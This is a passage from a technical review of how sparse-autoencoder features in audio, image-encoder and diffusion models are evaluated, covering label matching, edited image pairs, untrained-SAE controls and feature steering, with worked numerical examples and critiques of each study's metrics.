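This approach tests features on frames where the property is absent as well as where it is present, so a label that is too broad is less likely to pass. The measurements are also repeatable and fine enough to catch brief events. But the classifier combines thousands of features, so high accuracy doesn't mean that any one feature represents the note C5. Paek and colleagues didn't run the same classifier on the original codec vectors, so their results don't show whether the SAE made pitch easier to classify. They also don't report the accuracy of always guessing the most common class, which could be high for loudness because evenly spaced loudness classes can contain very different numbers of frames.

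The measurements can be wrong too. Kim, Salamon and colleagues (2018) designed the pitch tracker *CREPE* for recordings with one note at a time. Of the roughly 31 hours of audio, 11.2 hours were four-part chorales and 7.8 were drums. For the chorales and drums, the classifier may have learned to predict the tracker's output rather than a pitch listeners would hear.

Brightness is also a very incomplete measure of timbre. *The Timbre Perception Test (TPT)*, a paper on how well people distinguish timbres, describes timbre as multidimensional, whereas pitch and loudness each depend mainly on one physical quantity. Paek and colleagues measured brightness by the spectral centroid, the average frequency in a sound weighted by strength:

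$$C = \frac{\sum_i f_i m_i}{\sum_i m_i}$$

where $m_i$ is the strength at frequency $f_i$. A pure tone at 1,000 Hz has a centroid of 1,000 Hz, and so does a mixture of equally strong tones at 500 and 1,500 Hz, though they sound different. Paek and colleagues left instruments, rhythm and harmony for future work. Lin and Xia covered some of harmony by transposing recordings by known intervals.

Direct measurements could still check some of MusicGen's features. Singh and colleagues' project website includes a feature they call "Bb4 Pedal Tone", a held note at about 466 Hz. Researchers could measure how often the clips that activate it contain that note, how often it fails to activate on clips that do contain the note, and whether steering adds the note. A pitch tracker could also test the single-note feature, which might score badly with CLAP. Researchers would still need human listeners to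 judge "Epic Battle Music", another feature on the site.

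## Labelled image pairs and the test of telling trained from untrained autoencoders

Klotz and colleagues tested SAEs on the image encoders CLIP and DINOv2. They used a generator, FLUX.2, only to make edited copies of photographs, so the study doesn't measure any feature inside a generator. Unlike the studies of SDXL Turbo, FLUX.1 and MusicGen, it compares features with labels that people gave to each picture and tests whether the scores can distinguish a trained SAE from an untrained one.

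An untrained SAE has random weights, so it has learned nothing about the encoder. If it scores about as high as a trained SAE on a metric, a high score on that metric is no evidence that the trained SAE has learned anything.

The photographs came from CUB, which contains birds with labels for 312 attributes such as bill shape or breast pattern, and COCO, which contains everyday scenes with labels for 80 kinds of object. Klotz and colleagues took one vector per picture from the last layer of each encoder and trained four SAE designs on these vectors. Besides TopK and BatchTopK, they used Matryoshka SAEs, in which smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one must also reconstruct the vector, and JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate firing threshold for each feature. The dictionaries had between 128 and 4,096 features. All designs except JumpReLU used $k = 32$, the average number of attributes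 per bird.

### The MonoSemanticity score

One of the scores in the comparison needs no labels. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, introduced the MonoSemanticity score, which resembles the specificity score for SDXL Turbo. Instead of drawing ten strongly activating images, it uses every pair of images in a large collection and gives more weight to pairs in which both images activate the feature strongly:

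$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m}$$

Here $a_n$ is the feature's activation on image $n$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity of two images according to a separate encoder. (The paper prints the number of pairs as the denominator, but then a feature that fires on few images could never score near 1, and some features score 1.00.)

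Suppose three images have activations of 1, 0.8 and 0.1. The first two have a similarity of 0.8, the first and third 0.2, and the last two 0.3. The weights are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.08, so the score is 0.684/0.98 = 0.70. An unweighted average would be 0.43, because the third image would count as much as the others.

To compare the score with human judgement, Pach and colleagues showed crowd workers the top 16 images for each of two features. Three workers per question chose the set whose images looked more alike and more focused on one thing. Across 1,000 questions and 71 workers, the majority choice agreed with the score 79% of the time. Agreement was only 56% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and it rose steadily with the difference. For the largest differences, it was 93.5% according to the main text and 100% according to the appendix.

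The score is therefore a reasonable substitute for a person's impression of a gallery. But the study didn't check whether people could predict a feature's activation on new images, which a forced-choice test does.

The scores also depend heavily on the encoder used to measure similarity. In the last layer of CLIP, individual neurons averaged about 0.01 with DINOv2 as the encoder and 0.48 with a smaller version of CLIP. The features of one BatchTopK SAE averaged 0.19 with DINOv2 and 0.61 with the smaller CLIP. If the scores are rescaled so that the neurons' average is 0 and a perfect score is 1, the SAE scores 0.18 with DINOv2 and 0.25 with the smaller CLIP, so most of the apparent difference between the encoders disappears.

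The gap between neurons and features partly reflects sparsity. A neuron's activation is rarely at its minimum, so almost every image has some weight, and the score is near the average similarity of two random images. This would happen even if the neuron's top images all showed koalas. In contrast, a feature that fires on just two nearly identical photographs scores close to 1.

### Matching features to labels

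With labels, researchers can also count the images on which a feature should have fired but didn't. Klotz and colleagues treat a feature as on if its activation is above zero and off otherwise. They then compare its pattern with the images that have an attribute, using

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

Precision, $P$, is the share of images activating the feature that have the attribute. Recall, or sensitivity, $R$, is the share of images with the attribute that activate the feature. $F_1$ weights the two equally, while $F_{0.5}$ gives precision more weight.

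A single feature may match poorly because of feature splitting. In an invented example, the first four of eight images show birds with a striped breast. Feature A fires on striped sparrows, B on striped thrushes, and C on a mixture of striped and plain birds.

| Feature | Fires on images | Precision | Recall | $F_1$ | $F_{0.5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| B | 3, 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
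| C | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

By $F_1$, all three features look equally mediocre. But A and B together fire on exactly the right four images. Klotz and colleagues look for such groups with a form of matching pursuit, the method that ITDA uses to rebuild activation vectors, adapted to patterns of ones and zeros:

1. Pick the feature that best matches the attribute. With $F_{0.5}$, A and B tie at 0.83 and C trails at 0.63, so the method might take A.
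2. Remove the images that this feature explains. Images 3 and 4 remain.
3. Pick the feature that best matches the remainder, which is B.
4. Keep the new feature only if the group's $F_1$ on the full attribute rises. Here it rises from 0.67 to 1.00.

If the first step used $F_1$, the method could just as well start with C. Only image 4 would then be left to cover, and adding B would give a group that fires on images 1 to 6, with an $F_1$ of 0.80. Precision matters in the first step because later features can add images the group missed but can't remove images it wrongly fires on.

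A group counts as active if any of its features fires. This suits splits like the one between sparrows and thrushes, where each feature covers some of the cases. It doesn't suit Klotz and colleagues' example, in which "striped belly" splits into one feature for stripes and another for the belly. A group that fires on either would respond to striped wings and plain bellies, so the rule would have to require both features at once. The paper's formula for the overall score uses "and", but its algorithm uses "or". With "and", the group of A and B would score zero because the two never fire together.

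On real data, removing the explained images at each step raises scores substantially. For Matryoshka SAEs on COCO, taking the ten features with the highest individual scores gave an average of 0.08 with 256 features and 0.16 with 2,048, after subtracting the score of an untrained SAE. Matching pursuit with up to ten features gave 0.34 and 0.40. Klotz and colleagues settled on at most three features per attribute because scores hardly improved beyond that.

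They subtract the untrained score because a larger dictionary offers more chances for a feature to match a label by luck. The untrained SAE's matching score rose steadily as the dictionary grew from 128 to 4,096 features, for both encoders and both collections. Any study that searches thousands of features for the best match to a label needs a similar correction.

### Pairs that differ in one attribute

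A feature can match a label well because it responds to something that often appears with the labelled object. In one dictionary, the four top images for the feature that best matched "sports ball" were all about tennis, and at least one showed no ball. Removing the ball from a picture while leaving the court can help show whether such a feature responds to the ball or to its surroundings, because a ball feature should switch off.

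Photographs rarely provide such pairs. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) points out that even a handwritten "2" and a handwritten "3" usually differ in style and stroke width, not just in the digit. It therefore pairs real images so that their encoder vectors are as close as possible overall, which assumes that the distance between the vectors reflects everything except the digit.

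Klotz and colleagues had FLUX.2 make the pairs instead. For synCUB, they gave it a photograph of a bird, a reference picture with the desired attribute, such as a spotted breast, and instructions to keep the bird's identity, pose and background. For synCOCO, they had it remove every instance of one kind of object from a scene. They didn't try to add objects, because inserting a car where a table had stood would often look absurd.

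| | synCUB | synCOCO |
|---|---|---|
| edit | one bird attribute replaced | one kind of object removed |
| pairs generated | 3,063 | 9,000 |
| pairs kept | 2,933 | 2,534 |
| attributes or objects covered | 43 | 79 |

Their score for these pairs is called TAPAScore, short for targeted attribute perturbation alignment score. Let $m_S(x)$ be 1 if at least one feature in group $S$ fires on image $x$, and 0 otherwise. If $x'$ is the edited version of $x$, then

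$$\text{TAPAScore} = \text{mean}\big[m_{\text{add}}(x') - m_{\text{add}}(x)\big] - \text{mean}\big[m_{\text{rem}}(x') - m_{\text{rem}}(x)\big]$$

The "add" group matches the new attribute, and the "rem" group matches the one it replaced. Suppose FLUX.2 edits 100 bird images to change a plain breast to a striped one. The stripe group switches on in 60 pairs and off in 5, which gives (60 − 5)/100 = 0.55. The plain group switches on in 10 and off in 40, which gives (10 − 40)/100 = −0.30. The TAPAScore is 0.55 − (−0.30) = 0.85. The highest possible score is 2 for synCUB and 1 for synCOCO, where nothing is added. If the groups switch on and off at random, the score averages about zero.

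Only switching on or off counts. If a feature's activation falls from 8 to 1 when the ball disappears, the score registers no change.

### Trained, untrained and random

Klotz and colleagues ran the control with CLIP on trained SAEs of every design and size, an untrained TopK SAE, and random activations unrelated to the pictures. They included the MonoSemanticity score and two other existing measures. The Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS) trains a predictor to link features to labelled concepts. CKNNA measures how well pictures that are neighbours in the encoder's activations remain neighbours in the SAE's.

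| Score | Untrained SAE, compared with trained | Random activations, compared with trained |
|---|---|---|
| MonoSemanticity | barely changes | barely changes |
| FMS | barely changes on CUB, separates on COCO | barely changes on CUB, separates on COCO |
| CKNNA | rises | drops |
| matching score | drops clearly | drops clearly |
| TAPAScore | drops to near zero | drops to near zero |

The rise in CKNNA is the most striking failure, since the untrained SAE scores higher than the trained ones. This is probably because multiplying vectors by a large random matrix roughly preserves the distances between them, so similar pictures still activate similar sets of features. Training preserves these distances less well because it optimises features to reconstruct the vectors efficiently. CKNNA may measure neighbourhoods accurately without showing whether the features are meaningful.

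The MonoSemanticity result should be treated more cautiously. Pach and colleagues designed the score to rate single features, and Klotz and colleagues averaged it over whole dictionaries, which they acknowledge is a stand-in. The choice of images may also matter, because every photograph in CUB shows a bird, so even random activations select images that look alike. On the more varied ImageNet, with similarity measured using DINOv2, random activations should score close to the neurons' 0.01, while the last-layer SAEs that Pach and colleagues trained with $k = 20$ averaged between 0.12 and 0.23. The score would probably separate trained SAEs from random activations on ImageNet, but whether it would also separate them from an untrained SAE is unknown.

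The matching score and TAPAScore have an advantage in this control because both use labels, which an untrained SAE can fit only by chance. That is a good reason to use them, but it also means the control confirms only that they can detect labelled concepts.

### Stricter controls in language models

An untrained SAE is a weak baseline because none of it has been fitted to the data. Korznikov and colleagues built stronger baselines for language models by fixing part of an SAE at random values and training the rest. One version fixed the decoder directions. A second fixed the encoder weights, so training could adjust only the firing thresholds and the decoder. A third, called "soft-frozen", let the decoder directions change but kept each one's cosine similarity with its random starting direction at 0.8 or above.

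The soft-frozen SAEs scored 0.88 on automatic interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and they matched or beat the trained ones on a test of editing one fact about a city without changing others. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current scores can't establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

That conclusion is fair, but the soft-frozen version is less random than it sounds. A cosine of 0.8 allows a turn of about 37 degrees. A random direction in the model's 2,304 dimensions is almost perpendicular to any given target, and turning it that far towards the target raises their cosine to about 0.6. The SAEs with completely fixed parts are cleaner controls, and they performed worse. With fixed decoder directions, explained variance was 0.58 against 0.85 for a trained JumpReLU SAE, and in the BatchTopK comparison the editing score was 0.57 to 0.62 against 0.72 to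 0.74.

The results differed when the test was to find one feature that predicts a labelled concept. In one setting, the best single feature reached an accuracy of 0.70 with fixed decoder directions, the same as in the trained SAE, and 0.65 with a fixed encoder. Chance was 0.50. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to scale, because among tens of thousands of features a few will correlate with almost any concept by accident.

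Their fixed-decoder control would be a useful addition to the tests on birds. The matching score and TAPAScore depend only on when features fire, so neither tests the decoder. An SAE with a well-trained encoder but random decoder directions might pass both, yet steering with its features could produce something unrelated to their labels.

A separate control randomizes the network the SAE is trained on, rather than the SAE itself. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomized versions of them. In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In another, they kept the trained word embeddings and randomized everything else. A language model then explained 100 features per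 SAE and used each explanation to judge marked passages of text.

For the largest model, the scores for trained and randomized networks overlapped. Scores fell to about chance when each occurrence of a word got a new random vector, so the procedure wasn't giving everything a high score. In smaller models, the randomized networks scored lower than the trained ones.

The features did differ. In randomized networks they tended to fire on one or a few particular tokens at every depth, while in trained networks they fired on more tokens in later layers. A feature for a single word is easy to explain and detect, so it scores well even when the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score doesn't establish that an SAE found learned features, not that SAEs on trained models miss them.

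The visual counterpart of a single-word feature might be one for red patches or bright edges. An image network with random weights still passes on colour and brightness, so its SAE could contain features that a judge model would correctly label "red". Klotz and colleagues' control shows that training the SAE matters, but they didn't randomize the encoders, CLIP and DINOv2. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the match to labels depends on what the encoders have learned.

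### Larger dictionaries match better and respond worse

Klotz and colleagues used the two scores that passed their control to compare dictionary sizes. For TopK SAEs on CLIP's bird vectors, the corrected matching score kept rising up to 2,048 features, while TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. On COCO, matching improved with size for all four designs and levelled off at around 512 to 1,024 features. TAPAScore declined after that point for TopK and BatchTopK, and at 4,096 features for JumpReLU. Matryoshka SAEs kept improving up to 2,048 features but had lower scores overall.

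One possible explanation is that large dictionaries contain features for particular species. If most sparrows, thrushes and pipits in the collection have striped breasts, three species features together match "striped breast" fairly well. But a gull with stripes painted on its breast isn't a sparrow, thrush or pipit, so none of the three fires. In a smaller dictionary, one feature has to cover many species and may be closer to stripes in general.

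The limit of three features per attribute is also much tighter for a large dictionary than for a small one. With $k = 32$, the average feature in a dictionary of 128 fires on 25% of pictures, while in one of 4,096 it fires on 0.8%. The average bird attribute is present in about 10% of pictures (32 of 312). Three average features from the large dictionary could cover less than a quarter of those pictures even if they never misfired, which caps $F_1$ at about 0.37. Features vary in how often they fire, so some will do better.

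The decline in TAPAScore was milder with DINOv2, and for Matryoshka SAEs on birds the score was highest at the largest sizes. On CUB, the test error of BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs also rose with dictionary size, a sign that they were overfitting a small dataset. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size, which is sensible for a few thousand bird photographs. SDXL Turbo's dictionaries were trained on far more data and might behave differently.

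SAEs on CLIP that matched labels better also tended to respond better to edits on synCUB. On synCOCO, the correlation was close to zero for matching pursuit and negative for single features, so a good match to object labels didn't predict whether features would respond when the object was removed.

### Activation coherence and a deletion test

In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) tried to remove the MonoSemanticity score's dependence on the encoder used as judge, without adding labels. They found that two random pictures have an average cosine similarity of 0.52 in CLIP, 0.33 in BLIP2 (another vision-language encoder) and 0.07 in DINOv3. MonoSemanticity scores followed the same order, and were highest with CLIP as judge, whichever encoder's SAE was being rated.

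Their replacement compares pictures by the SAE features they share. Each picture gets a list of the features that are more active than their average, and the similarity of two pictures is the intersection over union of their lists. If one picture's list is "wing", "beak" and "feather" and another's is "wing", "beak" and "sky", they share two features out of four, so their similarity is 0.5. A feature's score is the average similarity over pairs of pictures that activate it.

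To test whether the score predicts anything useful, Filus and Pokuciński trained a linear classifier on each SAE's features to recognise 100 kinds of object. They then zeroed the features that mattered most for one class and measured how much accuracy on that class dropped. For each encoder, they correlated this drop with the average score of 18 SAEs. Each cell gives the correlation for the new score, then for MonoSemanticity.

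| Encoder | 1 feature removed | 4 removed | 32 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.84 / 0.88 | 0.88 / 0.89 | 0.87 / 0.92 |
| CLIP | 0.78 / 0.72 | 0.86 / 0.65 | 0.16 / 0.00 |
| BLIP2 | 0.72 / 0.82 | 0.62 / 0.75 | 0.73 / 0.58 |

The new score did better for CLIP, whose embeddings of random pictures are the most alike, and slightly worse for DINOv3. But sparsity could produce much of the correlation in both columns. The 18 SAEs had $k$ set to 10, 32 or 64. Removing four features can take away 40% of a picture's active features when $k$ is 10, but only 6% when $k$ is 64, and the SAEs with the smallest $k$ also tended to have higher coherence scores. Comparing SAEs with the same $k$ would show how much of the correlation remains.

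The score also favours features tied to one setting. A feature that fires on straw hats at the beach, on a farm and in a market scores lower than one that fires on them only at the beach, because its pictures have little else in common. An untrained SAE might score well too, since it also gives similar pictures similar sets of active features, but Filus and Pokuciński didn't include one.

### What labels leave out and edits add

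Labels avoid some of these problems, but they cover only what annotators listed. CUB's 312 attributes describe the colours, shapes and patterns of bird parts, so a feature for backlighting or blurred foliage matches none of them. The score uses at most three features per attribute, which limits it to 936 features on CUB and 240 on COCO. In a dictionary of 4,096, at least 3,160 features therefore don't affect the CUB score, whether they are excellent or meaningless. The method measures how well a dictionary covers a list of concepts, not the quality of a typical feature or whether the matched features would return after retraining with another seed.

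The labels also contain errors. Among the top images Klotz and colleagues examined for "striped breast", one clearly striped bird had the wrong label. But for "orange upperparts", three of the four top images counted as mistakes because they showed birds with orange undersides. The features had apparently captured the colour but not its place on the body. For the rare attribute "purple underparts", none of the four top images was right, probably because the SAE had seen too few examples to learn it.

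Edited pairs can change more than intended. An automatic classifier flagged suspicious pairs for human review, but it missed many faulty ones. In synCOCO, reviewers rejected 36% of the pairs that had passed the classifier, mostly because part of the object was still there, and they checked every pair that remained. In synCUB, they reviewed only flagged pairs. A later blind check rejected 10.7% of a sample of unflagged ones, so about one in ten of the unflagged bird pairs is probably faulty.

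Klotz and colleagues also found that the groups for untouched attributes switched on or off in 12% of cases on synCOCO and 21% on synCUB. They call this drift low, but 21% is a lot if only one attribute changed. Some of it could come from features close to their firing threshold, and some from FLUX.2 redrawing the whole picture slightly differently. Asking FLUX.2 to redraw each bird without changing anything would help separate these causes, because any switching would then come from the redrawing alone.

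### Running the test inside a generator

To use this test on a diffusion model, researchers could add identical noise to both pictures in a pair and run one denoising step on each, so that the edit is the only difference between the inputs. At high noise levels, the stripes on a breast would be invisible, so a feature's failure to respond there should not count against it. Researchers would need to run the test at several noise levels and match features to labels separately at each, because a label that fits a feature late in denoising may not fit it early on.

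The rule for when a feature counts as active would also have to change. CLIP and DINOv2 gave one vector per picture, but SDXL Turbo gives one for every position in the grid. Even with $k = 10$, up to half of a block's features could fire somewhere in a single image, so a "fires anywhere" rule would match almost anything. Researchers could instead average each feature over the part of the picture that the edit changed, as RIEBench does with its masks. RIEBench's prompt pairs, such as the bunny and the pig from the same generation seed, could also be test material, though the two images differ in more ways than a photograph and its edited version do.

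Even then, the test would only show that a feature responds to stripes. For a generator, it also matters whether turning the feature up produces stripes and leaves the rest of the bird alone. *CASL* proposes a score for this, the editing precision ratio, which uses classifiers to compare pictures before and after an edit:

$$\text{EPR} = \frac{\text{average change in the target attribute}}{\text{average change in the other attributes}}$$

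Edits meant to add a smile scored 4.5, compared with 0.7 for faces that the generator only reconstructed. The score ignores the direction of a change, so a frown can count as much as a smile. A barely visible edit can also score highly if it alters the other attributes even less. Keeping the sign of each change, as TAPAScore does, would fix the first problem, and requiring a minimum change in the target attribute would fix the second.

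The smile scores also depend on an additional linear map, which *CASL* trains on 1,000 real images per concept to turn feature activations into an edit. With enough features to combine, this map might produce a smile even from random features. Repeating the experiment with an untrained SAE and a newly trained map would show how much the learned features contribute.

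## Reconstruction and steering compared across 150 autoencoders in D-Scope

Xu and colleagues tested whether a single feature can change one part of a generated picture, such as the colour of a dress, and leave the rest alone. They trained SAEs on five layers each of SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, two diffusion transformers that generate an image in one step. They used three SAE designs (TopK, JumpReLU and the older L1, which penalises the sum of the activations) and five ways of preparing the input, which makes 2 × 5 × 3 × 5 = 150 SAEs. Each has 18,432 features and comes from a single training seed, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

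### Good reconstruction from a nearly empty dictionary

A TopK SAE at layer 2 of Nitro-1-PixArt explained 99.97% of the variance with a dictionary utilization of 1.5%, or about 280 features. Dictionary utilization is the share of features that fired at least once during the last 256,000 activation vectors before the SAE was saved.

A feature that fires once in training may still be too rare for anyone to judge. Xu and colleagues therefore also measured visual-evidence coverage. They drew 184 features at random from each dictionary, ran the SAE on 1,000 generated images and counted the features that fired in at least 64 of the images. For the SAE at layer 2, coverage was 0.5%, or one feature out of 184.

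An average quality score can hide this problem because it includes only the features that someone can judge. For each feature that passed, Xu and colleagues cut out the 64 patches where it fired most strongly and averaged their similarity according to DINOv3, an image encoder. These are four of the dictionaries for Nitro-1-PixArt:

| SAE | Explained variance | Utilization | Features judged, of 184 | Average patch similarity |
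|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, layer 2, unprocessed input | 99.97% | 1.5% | 1 | 0.155 |
| TopK, layer 2, LayerNorm | 99.97% | 1.8% | 2 | 0.293 |
| JumpReLU, layer 20, RMS scaling | 95.2% | 2.1% | 3 | 0.350 |
| TopK, layer 26, mean-centred | 94.5% | 100% | 183 | 0.223 |

The JumpReLU dictionary has the highest average similarity of the four, but that average is taken over only three features. The last dictionary has the lowest explained variance and is the only one with many features for a person to inspect.

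Coverage penalizes features that accurately detect rare things, as does the lower limit in the filter for MusicGen's features. Coverage has no upper limit, so a feature that fires on nearly everything would pass.

The 99.97% may also be less impressive than it looks because Xu and colleagues pooled all the numbers in all the activation vectors and took a single variance. Suppose each vector has two numbers, one always 99 or 101 and the other always −1 or 1, with both values equally common. The pooled variance is 2,501. An SAE that ignored its input and always returned (100, 0) would leave errors with a variance of 1, so its explained variance would be 1 − 1/2,501 = 99.96%. Korznikov and colleagues instead measured variation around the mean vector, which would give the same SAE a score of 0.

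Constant offsets like the 100 in this example can also kill features. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, split a feature's score into two parts:

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \mu + w \cdot (x - \mu)$$

Here $w$ is the feature's encoder weights and $\mu$ the mean activation. If one number in $x$ is always about 1,000 and the rest vary by about 1, a weight of +0.01 on that number adds 10 to every score, so the feature always fires, while a weight of −0.01 subtracts 10, so it never fires. The random starting weights therefore determine, before training begins, whether most features will always fire or never fire. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the size of the mean relative to the variation had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the share of features that started out dead under TopK.

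The remedy is to start the SAE's offset at the mean activation. Xu and colleagues tried both the mean and the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to the activations. Both forms of centring raised utilization in every comparison. But at layer 2 of Nitro-1-PixArt, centring on the mean raised the TopK SAE's utilization only from 1.5% to 7.4%, and coverage stayed at one feature. Simon and colleagues found that centring isn't enough when a few directions carry nearly all the variance, as in some models' early layers. Whitening solved the problem in their tests, as it did in FLUX.1, but Xu and colleagues didn't include it in their comparisons.

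### From a text query to one feature

A user has to find the right feature among thousands to steer a picture. Surkov and colleagues had GPT-4o write captions for this purpose, and RIEBench compares activations from a source and a target image. Xu and colleagues needed neither because they described each feature by the image patches that activate it.

They ran each SAE on 10,000 generated images. For every feature, they took the 64 images in which it fired most strongly and cut out one patch from each, four grid positions wide and four high. SigLIP 2 turned the patches into vectors, and their weighted average is the feature's visual centroid:

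$$v_i = \nu\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{64} a_{ij}\, e_{ij}\Big)$$

where $e_{ij}$ is the vector for patch $j$, $a_{ij}$ the feature's activation there, and $\nu$ rescales the result to length one. Features that fired in fewer than 64 images got no place in the search index.

SigLIP 2 also turns a query such as "red dress" into a vector. Direct retrieval picks the feature whose centroid has the highest cosine similarity to that vector. This may be a feature for dresses of any colour, and steering with it won't make a dress red. To avoid this, contrastive retrieval subtracts the vector for a reference query, here "dress", before searching.

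In a two-dimensional example, let the first coordinate stand for "dress" and the second for "red". The query "red dress" is (0.8, 0.6) and "dress" is (1, 0). A dress feature with centroid (1, 0) has a similarity of 0.8 to "red dress", and a redness feature with centroid (0, 1) has a similarity of 0.6, so direct retrieval returns the dress feature. Subtracting "dress" from "red dress" gives (−0.2, 0.6), or (−0.32, 0.95) when scaled to length one. The redness feature has a similarity of 0.95 to this vector, and the dress feature has −0.32.

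*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) already describes a similar text search over a network's neurons, which subtracts a vector for background content, such as the words "a photo of". The reference query can also remove the object itself.

### The 1,000-case benchmark

The benchmark has 100 target concepts, 20 each for colour, material, texture or pattern, local appearance, and state or shape. Each appears in ten scenes. In five, the original prompt leaves the attribute unspecified, and in the other five it specifies a conflicting one. For the target "rose in full bloom", one prompt mentions a single rose in a garden, and its paired prompt mentions a closed rose bud.

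A segmentation model marks the object in the original picture. The generator then starts again from the same prompt and noise, and at every denoising step the program adds the retrieved feature's direction inside the marked region:

$$h' = h + M\,\rho\,R(t)\,u$$

Here $h$ is the activation at one position, $M$ is 1 inside the region and 0 outside, $u$ is the feature's decoder direction, scaled to length one, and $R(t)$ is the typical length of an activation at step $t$. With a strength $\rho$ of 0.15, the added vector is 15% as long as a typical activation.

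Xu and colleagues used two measures. Regional gain is the rise in SigLIP 2 similarity between the query and a crop around the object. LPIPS outside the region measures how much the rest of the picture changed. For comparison, they built a dense direction without an SAE. They generated a new picture from a prompt that described the finished edit, averaged the activations over the object in the original and new pictures, and took the difference. They applied this direction the same way as the features.

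All steering was at layer 14, so it didn't involve the nearly empty dictionary at layer 2. Each model had 15 dictionaries. A third setting used SANA, the slower model from which SANA-Sprint was distilled, with SANA-Sprint's dictionaries. Gains are in thousandths.

| | SANA-Sprint | Nitro-1-PixArt | SANA |
|---|---|---|---|
| direct retrieval, average gain | 21.8 | 17.9 | 19.8 |
| contrastive retrieval, average gain | 30.6 | 19.9 | 28.4 |
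| contrastive retrieval, best dictionary | 33.4 | 22.6 | 30.0 |
| dense reference | 38.8 | 29.0 | 34.8 |
| dictionaries where contrast reduced outside change | 8 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The best of the 15 dictionaries for SANA-Sprint was a mean-centred L1 SAE. Steering with one of its features produced a gain of 33.4, which is 86% of the dense reference's gain of 38.8. This is a good result for a method that never sees a target picture, but the average for SANA-Sprint was lower, at 79%. Colours and textures were fairly easy to change, while states and shapes were harder.

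Contrastive retrieval had the higher average gain in all 45 comparisons, but it didn't reliably limit changes to the rest of the picture. In SANA, those changes increased for every dictionary. A dense direction mixes everything that differs between two pictures. Single features chosen by contrastive retrieval made cleaner edits than the dense direction for all 15 dictionaries on Nitro-1-PixArt, but for none of them in the two SANA settings, where the dense direction had a higher gain and changed the rest of the picture less.

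The choice of strength complicates these comparisons. For each picture, Xu and colleagues tried ten strengths from 0.05 to 1.5, kept the one with the highest regional gain and reported LPIPS for that same picture. This rule could select a strength that causes much more change outside the region for a tiny extra gain. In one example with a red dress, doubling the strength from 0.15 to 0.30 did not increase the gain but nearly doubled the change outside the region. Comparing the methods at equal gain would show which directions are more local.

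### SigLIP 2 as retriever, selector and judge

D-Scope used SigLIP 2 to select the feature, set the steering strength and score the result. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, a guide for authors and reviewers, describes reusing the same data for selection and testing as circular analysis, or "double dipping".

Choosing the best of ten strengths inflates the gain, just as choosing the best of several labels can inflate a CLAP score. If a useless direction's ten gains were independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 thousandths, the largest would average about 15 thousandths. Subtracting 15 from both the best SANA-Sprint dictionary's gain and the dense reference's would lower the dictionary's share of the reference gain from 86% to (33.4 − 15)/(38.8 − 15) = 77%. Pictures made at neighbouring strengths resemble each other, so the real inflation is probably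 smaller. Still, Xu and colleagues' finding that every dictionary had a positive average gain, from 13.8 to 33.4, is weaker evidence than it seems, because useless directions could also show positive gains.

Research on picking the best of many generated images shows how much judges can disagree. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) generated many pictures per prompt with FLUX.1-dev and used different models to choose among them. They then used Gemini to grade the chosen pictures from 0 to 100.

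| Model that chose the picture | CLIP score | Gemini's grade |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.71 | 84.29 |
| aesthetic predictor | 0.69 | 86.04 |
| CLIP | 0.82 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward, trained on human preferences | 0.74 | 87.09 |
| all three combined | 0.77 | 88.18 |

CLIP's choices scored highest by a wide margin on CLIP's own score, but Gemini ranked them third out of four. Ma and colleagues call this "verifier hacking". *Flash-BoN* (Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with the prompt "a plate without a banana but with two apples". ImageReward chose a picture with a banana and scored it far higher than the other models' choices.

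The same thing could happen with features. If SigLIP 2 confused rust with red, it might retrieve a rust-coloured feature for "red dress" and then give the rust-coloured dress a high score. Steering could also produce an odd texture that SigLIP 2 associates with the query.

Circularity is less of a concern when comparing direct and contrastive retrieval. Both methods used the same ten steering strengths and the same judge, SigLIP 2. Direct retrieval searched with the same text that SigLIP 2 later used for scoring, while contrastive retrieval did not. If the shared judge alone were producing the gains, direct retrieval should have had the advantage, but it did worse in every comparison.

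Xu and colleagues could use the pictures they already have to remove much of the problem. They generated each case with three seeds, so they could choose the steering strength on two seeds and report the gain on the third. Using a different judge for the final score would address SigLIP 2's mistakes.

### Other evaluators and controls

Unlike the listening test for MusicGen, the benchmark has no human ratings of the steered pictures and no random directions for comparison. It used DINOv3 to measure how similar a feature's activating patches were and LPIPS to measure how much the picture changed outside the steered region, but neither measures whether steering made the intended change, such as turning a dress red.

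The appendices include a separate test with different judges. Xu and colleagues trained a style classifier for each generator and tried to suppress ten styles, such as mosaic and watercolour, using one feature for each. Wherever the feature was strongly active, they replaced its activation with a negative value. With the dictionaries they chose, the classifier no longer detected the style in 53.8% of SANA-Sprint's pictures and 44.0% of Nitro-1-PixArt's. When they applied the suppression rule for a different style as a control, the figures were 3.5% and 1.2%.

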